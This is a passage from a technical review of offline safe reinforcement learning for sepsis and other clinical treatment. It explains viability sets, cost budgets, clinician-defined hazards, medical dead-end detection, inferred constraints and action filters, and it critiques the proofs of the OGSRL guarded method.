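The recovery theorem concerns a set of safe states $\mathcal{C}$ in which, from every state, the recorded behaviour has a probability of at least $\alpha$ of staying in $\mathcal{C}$ without a violation. Suppose the network's estimates are never more than $\varepsilon_-$ too low or $\varepsilon_+$ too high. If $\varepsilon_+ < p_{\min} \le \alpha - \varepsilon_-$, then in every round

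$$\mathcal{C} \subseteq \widehat{\mathcal{K}}_k \subseteq \mathcal{K}_k,$$

where $\widehat{\mathcal{K}}_k$ is the learned set. The learner keeps everything in $\mathcal{C}$ and admits no state that the exact recursion would have removed. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the whole feasible region, the learner recovers it exactly.

With $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and errors of up to 0.05 either way, doctors must have chosen a safe continuation at least 15% of the time in every state of $\mathcal{C}$. Suppose that in state 2 of the chain they gave only 5% of patients the treatment that leads back to state 1. The theorem then doesn't cover state 2, and the learner may drop it once no recorded patient has enough safe steps to protect it. Nobody can check the error bounds from the data either, because they must hold in every state that remained after the previous round.

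The theorem also assumes *deterministic transitions*, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Without this assumption, the share of good outcomes no longer shows whether a safe action exists. If every treatment in some state leads to a violation 90% of the time, about a tenth of the records are still labeled 1, and the state is still counted as safe. Records of patients who had several safe steps by luck could also keep it in the safe set.

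#### A test against a known answer

The method's first experiment uses a simulated car that drives at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. Three numbers describe its state, so a fine grid gives an accurate reference for the true region. The learners trained on 200,000 recorded steps, and the test covered 60,000 states.

| | Monotone Viability Learning | FISOR |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the true region | 99.3% | 94.5% |
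| Unsafe states accepted | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| Safe states rejected | 0.62% | 5.52% |

Monotone Viability Learning maps the safe region more accurately, but FISOR's only mistakes are safe states that it marks as unsafe. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* attributes this caution to FISOR's zero cut-off, which doesn't correspond exactly to the true boundary. Discounting alone can't explain the caution, because discounting can only make the estimated safe region too large. The expectile regression is a more likely cause, because the recorded steering was random and few random choices near the obstacle avoid a crash.

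The car meets the theorem's assumptions unusually well because its motion is deterministic and the recorded steering covers the full range of actions from starting points across the map. Hospital records have neither property. They may also contain too few violations to show where the boundary lies, a problem that *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses by generating costs from a learned model.

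To choose an action, the method starts from a policy that imitates high-reward, low-cost trajectories. It takes the imitated action if the estimated probability of a safe continuation is at least 0.99. Otherwise it picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, assuming that the recorded behaviour is followed afterwards. When outcomes are random, accepted actions can still lead to harm. Over eighteen actions that each have exactly a 99% chance of a safe continuation, the chance of at least one failure is 17%.

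### When outcomes are random

If every treatment in the five-state chain also had a 1% chance of sending the patient straight to state 5, no action would lead into $\mathcal{K}_0$ with probability one, so $\mathcal{K}_1$ would be empty. This is correct, because no state is safe with certainty, but it is useless to a doctor, who still needs to know that states 1 and 2 are far better than state 4. A shorter horizon wouldn't help, because the set is empty after a single step.

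Requiring only some chance of staying safe forever can fail in the same way. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) notes that a constant risk at every step makes infinite-horizon guarantees impossible. With a 1% risk per block, 63% of patients would have a violation within 100 blocks. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that a system with unbounded random disturbances eventually leaves any bounded set. Both papers therefore use guarantees over a fixed number of steps.

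*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) shows that the total risk can sometimes be limited even when disturbances are unbounded, but the risk of a first violation has to shrink fast enough. If it starts at 1% and halves every block, the total stays below 2% for ever. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) gives a related condition for a system under a fixed policy. The system has a positive chance of staying safe for ever only if the safe states contain a closed, bounded set that it never leaves, whatever the disturbance. In a hospital model, recovery and discharge could form such a set. A patient still in intensive care with a 1% risk would remain outside the probability-one set.

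FISOR's set doesn't become empty, because its regression averages over outcomes. With the two scores −1 and $M$, let $T$ be the number of steps until a violation, with $\gamma^T = 0$ if none ever happens. The same repeated step as before gives, for the safest policy,

$$V(s) = (M+1)\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] - 1.$$

When $\gamma$ is close to 1, $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ is roughly the probability of ever having a violation. The test $V \le 0$ then amounts to a chance constraint that limits this probability to about $1/(M+1)$. The FISOR paper introduced the test as a hard constraint, which it is if outcomes are deterministic. With random outcomes, $M$ sets how much risk the policy may accept. The next table uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.9$.

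| $M$ | Doomed state first accepted | Share of recorded actions that must be safe | Accepted risk of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 steps ahead | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 179 steps ahead | 35% | 17% |
| 25 | 325 steps ahead | 73% | 4% |
| 100 | 460 steps ahead | 92% | 1% |

A designer who wants a 1% risk limit needs $M$ of about 100, and the learner will reject any state where fewer than 92% of recorded actions were safe. Moving $\tau$ closer to 1 would lower that threshold but make the estimate depend on fewer records.

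Risk can also build up, as it did under the probabilistic shield. If the repeated treatment in that example had a 3% risk of a violation in each block, its hazard with $M = 25$ would be −0.23, so FISOR would permit it every time. After 18 blocks, 42% of patients would have entered the unsafe state. Zheng and colleagues say that random disturbances and probabilistic limits can be challenging for their method.

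### Budgets for costs that add up

A region that forbids every violation is too strict for harms that are acceptable in small amounts. *FAWAC* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls a state feasible if some policy can keep its expected future cost within a limit $\kappa$. Like constraints-penalised Q-learning, this definition allows every patient the full $\kappa$ of future cost, regardless of the cost already incurred.

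Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, let the allowance change as treatment goes on. Let $V_c^*(s)$ be the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $Q_c^*(s,a)$ the same if the doctor first takes action $a$. For a remaining budget $\eta$, the safe states and actions are

$$\{s : V_c^*(s) \le \eta\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \{a : Q_c^*(s,a) \le \eta\}.$$

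With deterministic outcomes, the budget can follow the rule from the second section, $\eta' = (\eta - c)/\gamma$. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a deterministic policy then meets the total-cost limit exactly when it always chooses from the safe actions.

This rule can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the budget is 1.35 and a treatment has no immediate cost. Half the patients move to a state where further cost is avoidable, and half to a state where the lowest expected cost is 2. The treatment's expected cost is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so it is allowed. Every patient's new budget is then $1.35 / 0.9 = 1.5$, which is less than 2, so patients in the second state have no permitted action.

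*Soft budget tracking* replaces the rule with

$$\eta' = V_c^*(s') + \frac{\eta - Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Each patient's new budget is the unavoidable cost of their new state plus an equal share of the unused budget. In the example, the unlucky patients receive 2.5 and the lucky ones 0.5, which still averages 1.5. The same rule sets the starting budgets. If the limit is 1 and two equally common types of patient have unavoidable costs of 0.2 and 1.4, they start with budgets of 0.4 and 1.6.

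Because a permitted action has $Q_c^* \le \eta$, the new budget is never below $V_c^*(s')$, so there is always another permitted action. The expected cost stays within the budget because

$$c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta'] = c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_c^*(s')] + \eta - Q_c^*(s,a) = \eta,$$

and an induction over the remaining steps extends this to the whole trajectory. Averaged over starting states, the policy's cost is at most the original limit, provided that some policy can meet that limit at all. The guarantee concerns the average, as in an ordinary CMDP. A patient with repeated bad luck keeps receiving a larger budget.

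The condition is sufficient but no longer necessary, so the method may exclude some policies that meet the limit. Brahmanage and Kumar tested it in a small grid world where they could compute the best policy exactly. Their method's policy met the limit but earned slightly less reward than the best policy, and the gap closed as the randomness decreased.

The offline version first learns $V_c^*$ and $Q_c^*$ from the records, ignoring reward. It then gives each record a random budget of at least $Q_c^*(s,a)$, computes the next budget from the formula, and trains an ordinary offline method on the results. A patient's response to a drug doesn't depend on the budget, so each record can be reused with many budgets, and the final policy can be used with any limit without retraining.

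The proof assumes exact costs, but the learner has only estimates. If the learned values violate the Bellman equation by up to $e$ at each step, the same induction shows that the policy exceeds its budget by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. An error of 0.05 could therefore add up to 0.5 to the expected cost at $\gamma = 0.9$ and up to 5 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

When there are several costs, Brahmanage and Kumar give each its own budget and permit only the actions that are safe for all of them. The argument that a permitted action always exists then fails, because a state can be safe for each limit separately even though no action is safe for all of them. For example, one treatment might be the only one that meets the oxygen limit, and a different treatment the only one that meets the urine limit.

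## Where do safety limits for medical treatment come from?

The methods described so far assume that someone has already chosen a limit, such as an unsafe state or a maximum cost. Choosing one is difficult in medicine because doctors disagree about targets and no database marks which decisions were unsafe. Clinicians can write the limits themselves, or an algorithm can estimate them from patients' deaths or from what clinicians avoid doing. A hospital can also enforce a limit by checking each recommended dose before a patient receives it.

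### Limits written by clinicians

The simplest limits are a minimum for a vital sign, such as Yan and colleagues' 92% for oxygen saturation, and a maximum dose. For dangers that depend on both the patient and the dose, clinicians can list the hazardous state–action pairs, $\mathcal{H}$, and allow all others.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards for the AI Clinician, two of underdosing and two of overdosing. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

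| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 cases |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor dose, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| C | Mean arterial pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
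| D | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 mmHg, and over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose, above 240 mL an hour | 37.4% of 9,409 |

The clinicians on the team considered these choices unquestionably dangerous, according to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, but the doctors in the records made the choice in hazard A more than half the time. Some of those decisions were probably mistakes. However, Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to have lower SOFA scores and lower lactate, so their doctors may have judged that they could tolerate low blood pressure. Doctors also create other apparent hazards deliberately. They use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal after some brain haemorrhages, and they chose not to treat low blood pressure in some dying patients in the records. A rule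 that uses only blood pressure and dose forbids all of these decisions.

Clinicians made one of the four hazardous choices at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded decision points, or 2.2%. The AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. Its rate was lower for hazards A, B and D, but the difference for C was not statistically significant. The team then retrained it, subtracting 30 points from the reward for every hazardous decision, a penalty they chose by trial and error. The retrained version still made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians but only 6% fewer than the original version. With this kind of penalty, the policy will still choose a hazardous dose if the dose's estimated value before the penalty is more than about 30 points above the alternatives.

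A limit on abrupt changes compares two doses, so the state has to include the previous one. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, studied sudden changes in norepinephrine, a common vasopressor that acts within minutes. A sudden rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a sudden drop can make the pressure collapse. If $d_t$ is the dose in block $t$, their limit is

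$$|d_t - d_{t-1}| \le 0.75 \text{ µg/kg/min}.$$

The five dose levels have medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so the limit forbids only a jump between no drug and the highest dose. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is allowed because the change, 0.746, is within the limit. Clinicians made the forbidden jump in 2.6% of 2,160 test patients, and a learned policy made it in 35%. Jia and colleagues reduced the policy's rate to 7.9% by adding the latest dose change to the state and a penalty to the training objective.

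The penalty may have contributed little to this improvement. It depends on the dose with the highest estimated value, and a small change to the network usually leaves that dose the same. As written, the penalty therefore provides no gradient for training, and the extra state feature may account for most of the gain.

### States from which no treatment helps

Written limits require someone to know what is dangerous. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) try to learn what is dangerous from patients who died. They define a *medical dead-end* as a state from which death follows with probability one, whatever treatments the patient receives. This is a dead end as defined in the previous section, with death as the violation.

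Let $P_D(s,a)$ be the probability that treatment $a$ leads to a dead-end, and $F_D(s,a)$ the probability that it leads to immediate death. *Treatment security* requires, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \ge \lambda \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \pi(a \mid s) \le 1 - \lambda.$$

If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate death, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

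A learner can't check this directly without already knowing the dead-ends. Fatemi and colleagues instead set the reward to −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The best achievable value, $Q_D^*(s,a)$, is then minus the lowest possible probability of death after the treatment. That probability is the sum of $P_D$, $F_D$ and a third term, $M_D$, which is the probability that the patient avoids both outcomes at this step but dies later despite the best care. The theorem states that a policy satisfies treatment security for every $\lambda$ if

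$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a).$$

Since $M_D$ can't be negative, the right-hand side is at most $1 - (P_D + F_D)$, which is at most $1-\lambda$.

Suppose a treatment leads to a dead-end in 50% of cases and to immediate death in 10%. The other 40% of patients reach a state where even the best care leaves a 25% risk of death. The lowest possible probability of death is $0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.7$, so the theorem caps the probability of choosing the treatment at 30%. Treatment security alone would allow 40%, because it counts only the dead-ends and immediate deaths.

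As with the probabilistic shield, risk can still build up over successive blocks. If a treatment kills 10% of the patients who receive it in each block and leaves the rest unchanged, the policy is allowed to choose it 90% of the time, even when a perfectly safe treatment is available. At that rate, 82% of patients would be dead after 18 blocks.

#### What the sepsis records contained

Fatemi and colleagues used 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. They trained one network to estimate $Q_D^*$ and another to estimate the best chance of recovery. They raised a red flag when the median estimate across the 25 treatments fell below a threshold, which was −0.25 for the first network and 0.75 for the second.

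In the test group, the method marked more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death as harmful, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. It classified 2.7% of non-survivors, only about eight of 282 people, as being in a dead-end up to 48 hours before death. A red flag lasted more than eight hours for 32.6% of non-survivors and 0.5% of survivors. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the first flag, when treatments with better estimates seemed to be available.

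The flags are good evidence of high risk but weak evidence that death was inevitable. A true dead-end has a value of −1, far below the threshold of −0.25. In a true dead-end every treatment fails, but the median value across treatments can pass the threshold when only about half of them look risky. The theorem's guarantee also weakens if the estimates are too optimistic. If the network gave true dead-ends a value of only −0.25, the guaranteed cap on the probability of choosing a treatment with an 80% chance of leading to one would rise from 20% to 80%. Fatemi and colleagues warn doctors not to use the flags as treat-or-don't-treat decisions.

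The later paper *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates the whole distribution of outcomes instead of an average, to warn doctors earlier. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) applies the original idea to drugs that can damage the kidneys.

### Limits inferred from what clinicians do

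Doctors follow many limits that nobody has written down. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* tries to infer these limits from an expert's behavior. Given a reward and the expert's policy $\pi^E$, it searches for a cost function $c$ under which $\pi^E$ earns the most reward of any policy within the cost limit. If a treatment would earn more reward but the expert never uses it, the method infers that a constraint rules it out.

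Usually many cost functions pass this test. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole set. Let $A_r(s,a)$ be the advantage in reward of action $a$ over the expert's usual choice. A cost function belongs to the set exactly when, for every state and action,

$$Q_c(s,a) - V_c(s) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if the expert sometimes takes } a, \\ > 0 & \text{if the expert never takes } a \text{ and } A_r(s,a) > 0, \\ \le 0 & \text{if the expert never takes } a \text{ and } A_r(s,a) \le 0. \end{cases}$$

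Here $Q_c$ and $V_c$ are the expert's expected future costs with and without first taking $a$. The result requires either a cost limit of zero or an expert who never randomises.

For example, doctors always give a certain type of patient a medium dose, which has an expected reward of 28. The expected rewards of the other doses are 5 for none, 20 for low, 35 for high and 50 for very high. The inferred costs of the high and very high doses must be positive, but the doctors' choices don't determine their sizes, so costs of 1 and 1 fit as well as 0.01 and 100. The method places no limit on withholding the drug, because the low reward for withholding it already explains why doctors don't. If a designer later combined these costs with a reward that penalises side effects, withholding the drug might become attractive, and no inferred limit would prevent it.

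The answer also depends on the assumed reward. If side effects reduce the value of the two higher doses to 25, doctors are choosing the best dose and there is no limit to infer. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to assume the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. In two of the four grid worlds that Yue and colleagues tested, the inferred constraints never fully matched the real ones, because the expert had no reason to enter some of the forbidden squares anyway.

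Inferring only a reward doesn't solve the problem. In the toy example, the best policy under a limit of 1.6 discounted blocks on the drug treats 80% of patients in shock. Any reward that makes this mixture optimal without a limit must make giving and withholding the drug equally good. Always giving the drug is then optimal too, but it uses 1.82 blocks, which is over the limit. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) shows that in some processes every reward a learner could infer has this problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an active safety constraint makes it impossible to recover the expert's reward, even up to the usual harmless changes.

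Records from several tasks narrow down the possible limits, because a limit that applies to all the tasks must explain every expert's behaviour. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) proves guarantees for this approach even when the expert isn't optimal.

#### Forbidden states and doomed states

Even a perfect learner may recover a different limit from the one the expert had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that inverse learning from safe behaviour finds both the failure states and every state from which failure is inevitable. In the previous section's five-state chain, only state 5 is unsafe, but a careful doctor also keeps patients out of states 3 and 4 because they lead to state 5. Forbidding state 5 therefore allows the same policies as forbidding all three states,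 so we can't tell from the records which limit the doctor had in mind.

The inferred limit is useful where the records came from because it marks the dead ends there, but it can be wrong when the available treatments differ. If a new drug could return patients from state 3 to state 1, the limit would forbid state 3 even though it is no longer a dead end. At a hospital without the treatment that returns patients from state 2 to state 1, the limit would allow state 2 even though it is a dead end there. The proof also assumes that the expert never fails, but hospital records include patients who arrived too late for any treatment to save them.

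The amount of data needed is also a problem. Yue and colleagues' bound on the number of samples their learner needs grows with the inverse square of the smallest non-zero reward advantage, because a refusal is hard to interpret if the refused treatment would have been only slightly better. With 750 states, 25 doses, $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, a smallest advantage of 0.1 and a permitted error of 1 in total cost, the bound is about 23 trillion samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound also assumes that the learner can choose what to try, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) points out that such exploration is often costly or unsafe.

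#### The Constraint Transformer

Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, replace exploration with generated data. They train a model on MIMIC-III records to predict treatments and their effects, then use it to generate trajectories with an unrealistically high total reward. They label these as violations, assuming that only an unsafe policy could earn so much more reward than doctors do. A second network, the Constraint Transformer, learns to assign high costs to these trajectories and low costs to the recorded ones. It takes the patient's whole history as input, because doctors often treat patients with the same current readings differently.

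The labelling assumption is the weak point because the network learns to forbid a generated trajectory with a high reward, whether that reward comes from a better treatment or a model error.

The learned costs rose with mortality, lactate and SOFA scores. A standard algorithm without limits recommended a vasopressor dose above 0.75 µg/kg/min in 7.4% of decisions, compared with 2.3% for doctors. A policy that used the learned cost never recommended more than 0.11. Fang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range and regard the policy as not overly conservative. But doctors gave more than 0.9 in 1.7% of decisions, and a policy that never exceeds 0.11 would be of little use for those patients.

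Another reported result is hard to reconcile with that maximum. Measured against doctors' doses, the policy has a root-mean-square error of 1.13, while never giving the drug would have an error of 0.32. If the policy's highest dose is 0.11, its error can't be more than 0.43 (0.32 + 0.11) on the same data and scale.

### Filters applied when the policy is used

A filter checks each recommendation against a set of permitted doses, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$. If the policy recommends $a$, the patient receives

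$$a' = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s), \\ \text{a permitted replacement} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues enforce hard limits in this way for diabetes and sepsis treatment, and report that the recommendations agree better with safety guidelines (*Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications*).

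*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) takes four safety limits from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, an international set of treatment recommendations. It combines a filter with a policy that is penalised for violations during training. Without the filter, the trained policy broke the limits in 22.88% of decisions, the lowest rate of any method compared, and its patients had a 78.4% survival rate. Adding the filter cut violations to 0.41%. Zhang and Mi call this a 97.2% reduction, but their figures give 98.2%.

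The filter raised the share of decisions within the four limits from about 77% to 99.6%, and it changed about 21% of the policy's decisions. Some improvement was almost automatic, because the filter checks decisions against the same rules that define a violation. The result shows that the rules can be enforced, but a lower violation rate doesn't by itself mean that fewer patients are harmed. The 78.4% survival rate is for the policy without the filter.

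Overriding one of a policy's actions can also disrupt a treatment sequence whose steps depend on each other, and FISOR's hazard test can cause the same problem. For example, a policy may withhold fluids now because its next step is a high vasopressor dose. If the filter forbids that dose, the patient gets neither the fluids nor the high dose. Training the policy with the filter in place avoids this.

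Zhang and Mi tested their system on *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated decision process built from hospital records. Tests on this simulator can't measure the harm of an inadmissible dose or the benefit of blocking it. When a policy chooses a dose that the simulator classes as inadmissible in some state, the simulator gives the average result of the admissible doses. If two admissible doses lead to 70% and 80% survival, any inadmissible dose gives 75% survival in the simulator, even if it would kill most real patients.

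A filter can apply a rule only if the data include the variables that the rule uses. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) studies drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. One rule in its filter blocks antiplatelet drugs when the platelet count is below 50,000 per microlitre. The filter corrected all the violations, which made up 6% of the learned policy's decisions. Two other rules, on drug allergies and on statins in liver disease, had no effect because the registry lacked the necessary columns.

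### Who sets the threshold

In each of these approaches, someone still has to choose the threshold. The clinicians on a research team chose the hazards for the AI Clinician, and a guideline committee supplied the limits for Zhang and Mi's filter. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its safety cost mainly on blood lactate, which rises when tissues get too little blood. Fatemi and colleagues chose their red-flag thresholds to keep both false alarms and missed cases low. They also defined a yellow flag at −0.15, which warns earlier but produces more false alarms. How many false alarms to accept for an earlier warning is a medical judgement that the data can't settle.

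Different teams set different limits for the same drug. For the AI Clinician, a vasopressor dose counts as hazardous from 0.65 µg/kg/min, and only when blood pressure is high. Jia and colleagues treat doses above 0.5 as high, and Fang and colleagues use 0.75 as a critical threshold because research links higher doses to higher mortality. That link is a poor basis for a ceiling because it may be confounded, as the first section describes. There is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison over a range of values, which at least shows whether the conclusion depends on the cut-off.

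Limits also go out of date. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) is a newer edition of the guidelines than the one Zhang and Mi's filter is based on. A written rule is easy to check against the new edition, but an inferred cost function is harder to update because it was inferred from records of earlier practice.

### When a patient cannot meet the limit

Suppose the oxygen floor is 92%, a patient with failing lungs is at 85%, and the best available treatment would raise the reading to 89% by the next block. A filter that requires a predicted reading of at least 92% would block all 25 doses. The stroke filter handles such cases by forcing a conservative treatment. In sepsis, "conservative" could mean little fluid and no vasopressor, which is hazard A if the patient's blood pressure is low.

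The dead-end cap can also be impossible to satisfy. At a dead-end, the cap is zero for every treatment, but the policy's probabilities must add up to one. With 25 treatments, no policy can satisfy the caps once the average estimated risk of death across treatments exceeds 96%. With two treatments, the threshold is 50%. Yue and colleagues exclude such states from their theory of inferred costs because, they argue, no expert policy exists where every action breaks the limit.

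A limit on average cost avoids an empty constraint set because low costs for some patients can offset high costs for others. Suppose the limit is an average of one block below the floor per patient. If 5% of patients unavoidably spend six blocks below the floor, they contribute 0.3 blocks to the average, and everyone else must average at most 0.74. Healthier patients therefore face a stricter limit because sicker ones are in the same hospital.

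Another option is to measure each treatment against the best that this patient can achieve. If $Q_h(s,a)$ is the predicted worst shortfall after treatment $a$, the permitted set is

$$\{a : Q_h(s,a) \le \max\{0,\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s,a') + \tau\}\},$$

where $\tau$ is now a tolerance chosen by clinicians. The patient who can reach 89% has a smallest shortfall of 3 points. If that is also the worst shortfall still to come and the tolerance is 1 point, the set contains every treatment predicted to keep the reading at 88% or above. Patients who can stay above 92% keep the ordinary floor, provided their safest treatment leaves a margin of at least the tolerance. The set is never empty, so the policy can go on treating the sickest patients.

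A relative limit requires a good estimate of what is achievable, which a computer can calculate exactly if the model is small enough. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes how model checking, an exhaustive search of a decision process, can find the highest probability of survival under any policy. The same method could show which patients can stay above an oxygen floor. The search becomes infeasible as the number of states grows. Its result also depends on which treatments the model includes, so if doctors have never tried the one that would bring a patient's oxygen level to 92%, a level of 88% will satisfy the relative limit.

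## What does the guarded method for sepsis treatment prove, and what does it assume?

Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (OGSRL), which Yan and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2025, combines medical limits like those in the previous section with a limit learned from patient records. Its four formal results are meant to show that a learned policy stays where the data are reliable, meets its safety limits and earns nearly the highest reward possible. The argument's plan is sensible, but the May 2025 preprint contains errors and gaps, and at realistic settings its bounds are too loose to guarantee anything. The sepsis experiment looks better, but it used a different region from the one in the theorems, and its death rates come from a simulator.

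### Fitting a region around the records

OGSRL starts by fitting a model of rewards, costs and transitions to the records. It also fits a region around the recorded state–action pairs. The *guardian* is the test of whether a new pair lies inside that region. In the sepsis data each pair $x = (s,a)$ consists of 15 numbers, 13 for the patient's state and two for the doses. The region is

$$\widehat{\mathcal{U}} = \{x : q(x) \le 1\}, \qquad q(x) = e(x)^{\top} P\, e(x),$$

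where $e(x)$ lists every product of the 15 numbers up to degree $d$, and $P$ is a matrix of coefficients that never lets $q$ fall below zero. With $d = 1$ the region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. Higher degrees allow more complicated shapes, including separate pieces.

The learner chooses $P$ by solving

$$\min_{P}\; \log\det P^{-1} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(q(x_i) > 1\big) \le \alpha_c,$$

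where $N$ is the number of records. The constraint lets the region leave out at most a share $\alpha_c$ of them, and the objective makes the region small. For an ellipsoid the objective amounts to minimising the volume. For higher degrees it is only a stand-in for volume.

The degree matters a great deal. Suppose doctors gave some patients a dose between 0 and 1, gave others a dose between 4 and 5, and never gave anything in between. With $d = 1$ the region is a single interval, so if it covers both groups it also covers all the untried doses between them. With $d = 2$ the learner can use

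$$q(x) = 0.19\,(x-0.5)^2(x-4.5)^2,$$

which permits doses from about 0 to 1.2 and from 3.8 to 5. That removes most of the gap, although it still lets in a few doses that nobody received.

A state–action pair outside the region has a guardian cost $g$ of 1, and a pair inside has a cost of 0. The learner then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \widehat{V}_r^{\pi}(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \widehat{V}_g^{\pi}(\rho) \le \kappa_g, \qquad \widehat{V}_{c_j}^{\pi}(\rho) \le \kappa_j \;\text{ for each } j,$$

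where the hats mark values in the fitted model. The costs $c_j$ enforce the two medical minimums, 92% for oxygen saturation and 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour for urine output.

The patient's total fluid so far is one of the 13 state features, so the region can also exclude the long runs of routine fluid doses described earlier.

In their conference slides, Yan and colleagues describe the region as a probabilistic control-invariant set, a control engineering term for a set in which a controller can keep a system with high probability. The fitting problem does not ensure that the region has this property. The region covers the conditions patients were often in, including those they soon left for rarer ones. From some states inside the region, every available dose may lead out of it.

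### Theorem 1: the region lies inside the data support

Write $\mathcal{U}_{\mathrm{id}}$ for the data support. Theorem 1 states that for any $\alpha > 0$ and any $\alpha_c > \alpha$ there is a degree $d$ for which

$$\Pr\big[\,\widehat{\mathcal{U}} \not\subset \mathcal{U}_{\mathrm{id}}\,\big] \le \exp\big(-2N^2(\alpha_c - \alpha)\big).$$

The number $\alpha$ is the share of all possible records, not just those in the dataset, that an ideal region would leave out. When the gap between $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the formula requires only 13 records for 95% confidence. But 13 points can't enclose a volume in 15 dimensions, just as two points can't enclose an area. The learner could shrink the region's volume towards zero, so no smallest region would exist.

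The proof in the preprint's appendix ends with the exponent $-2N(\alpha_c-\alpha)^2$, the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality. The main text squares $N$ instead of the gap, apparently by mistake. With the usual form, the same gap and confidence require about 15,000 records. The inequality also assumes independent records, and blocks from the same patient are not independent. If each stay counts only once, the training data in the sepsis experiment (60% of 18,923 stays) provide about 11,400 records, fewer than the 15,000 required.

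Correcting the exponent leaves a larger problem. The proof has four steps:

1. A polynomial of high enough degree can follow the edge of the data support as closely as desired.
2. For some degree, the smallest region that leaves out a true share $\alpha$ therefore lies inside the support.
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, this ideal region also leaves out at most a share $\alpha_c$ of the $N$ records, with high probability, so the learner is allowed to choose it.
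4. The learner's own region scores at least as well on the objective, so it lies inside the ideal region.

Hoeffding's inequality applies in the third step because the ideal region doesn't depend on the records. The fourth step fails because a smaller region need not lie inside a larger one. If the ideal region covers doses from 0.5 to 4.5 and the learner's region covers 0.3 to 4.0, the learner's is smaller but includes doses below 0.5, which the ideal region leaves out. So the theorem's probability applies to the ideal region, which the learner never computes.

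A stronger inequality that holds for all regions of a given degree at once would cover a region chosen from the same data. With 15 numbers per record and $d = 2$, the polynomial has 3,876 coefficients, and a gap of 0.01 would require on the order of 39 million records. Even then, the inequality would show only that the region contains most future records. It wouldn't show that the region leaves out areas without records, because those areas don't affect the count. The method excludes them only by trying to keep the region small. This probably works with enough data and a high enough degree, but the preprint gives no valid rate.

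### Corollary 1: patients stay inside the support

Corollary 1 extends the result from the region to whole trajectories. If

$$N > \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(\alpha_c-\alpha)}},$$

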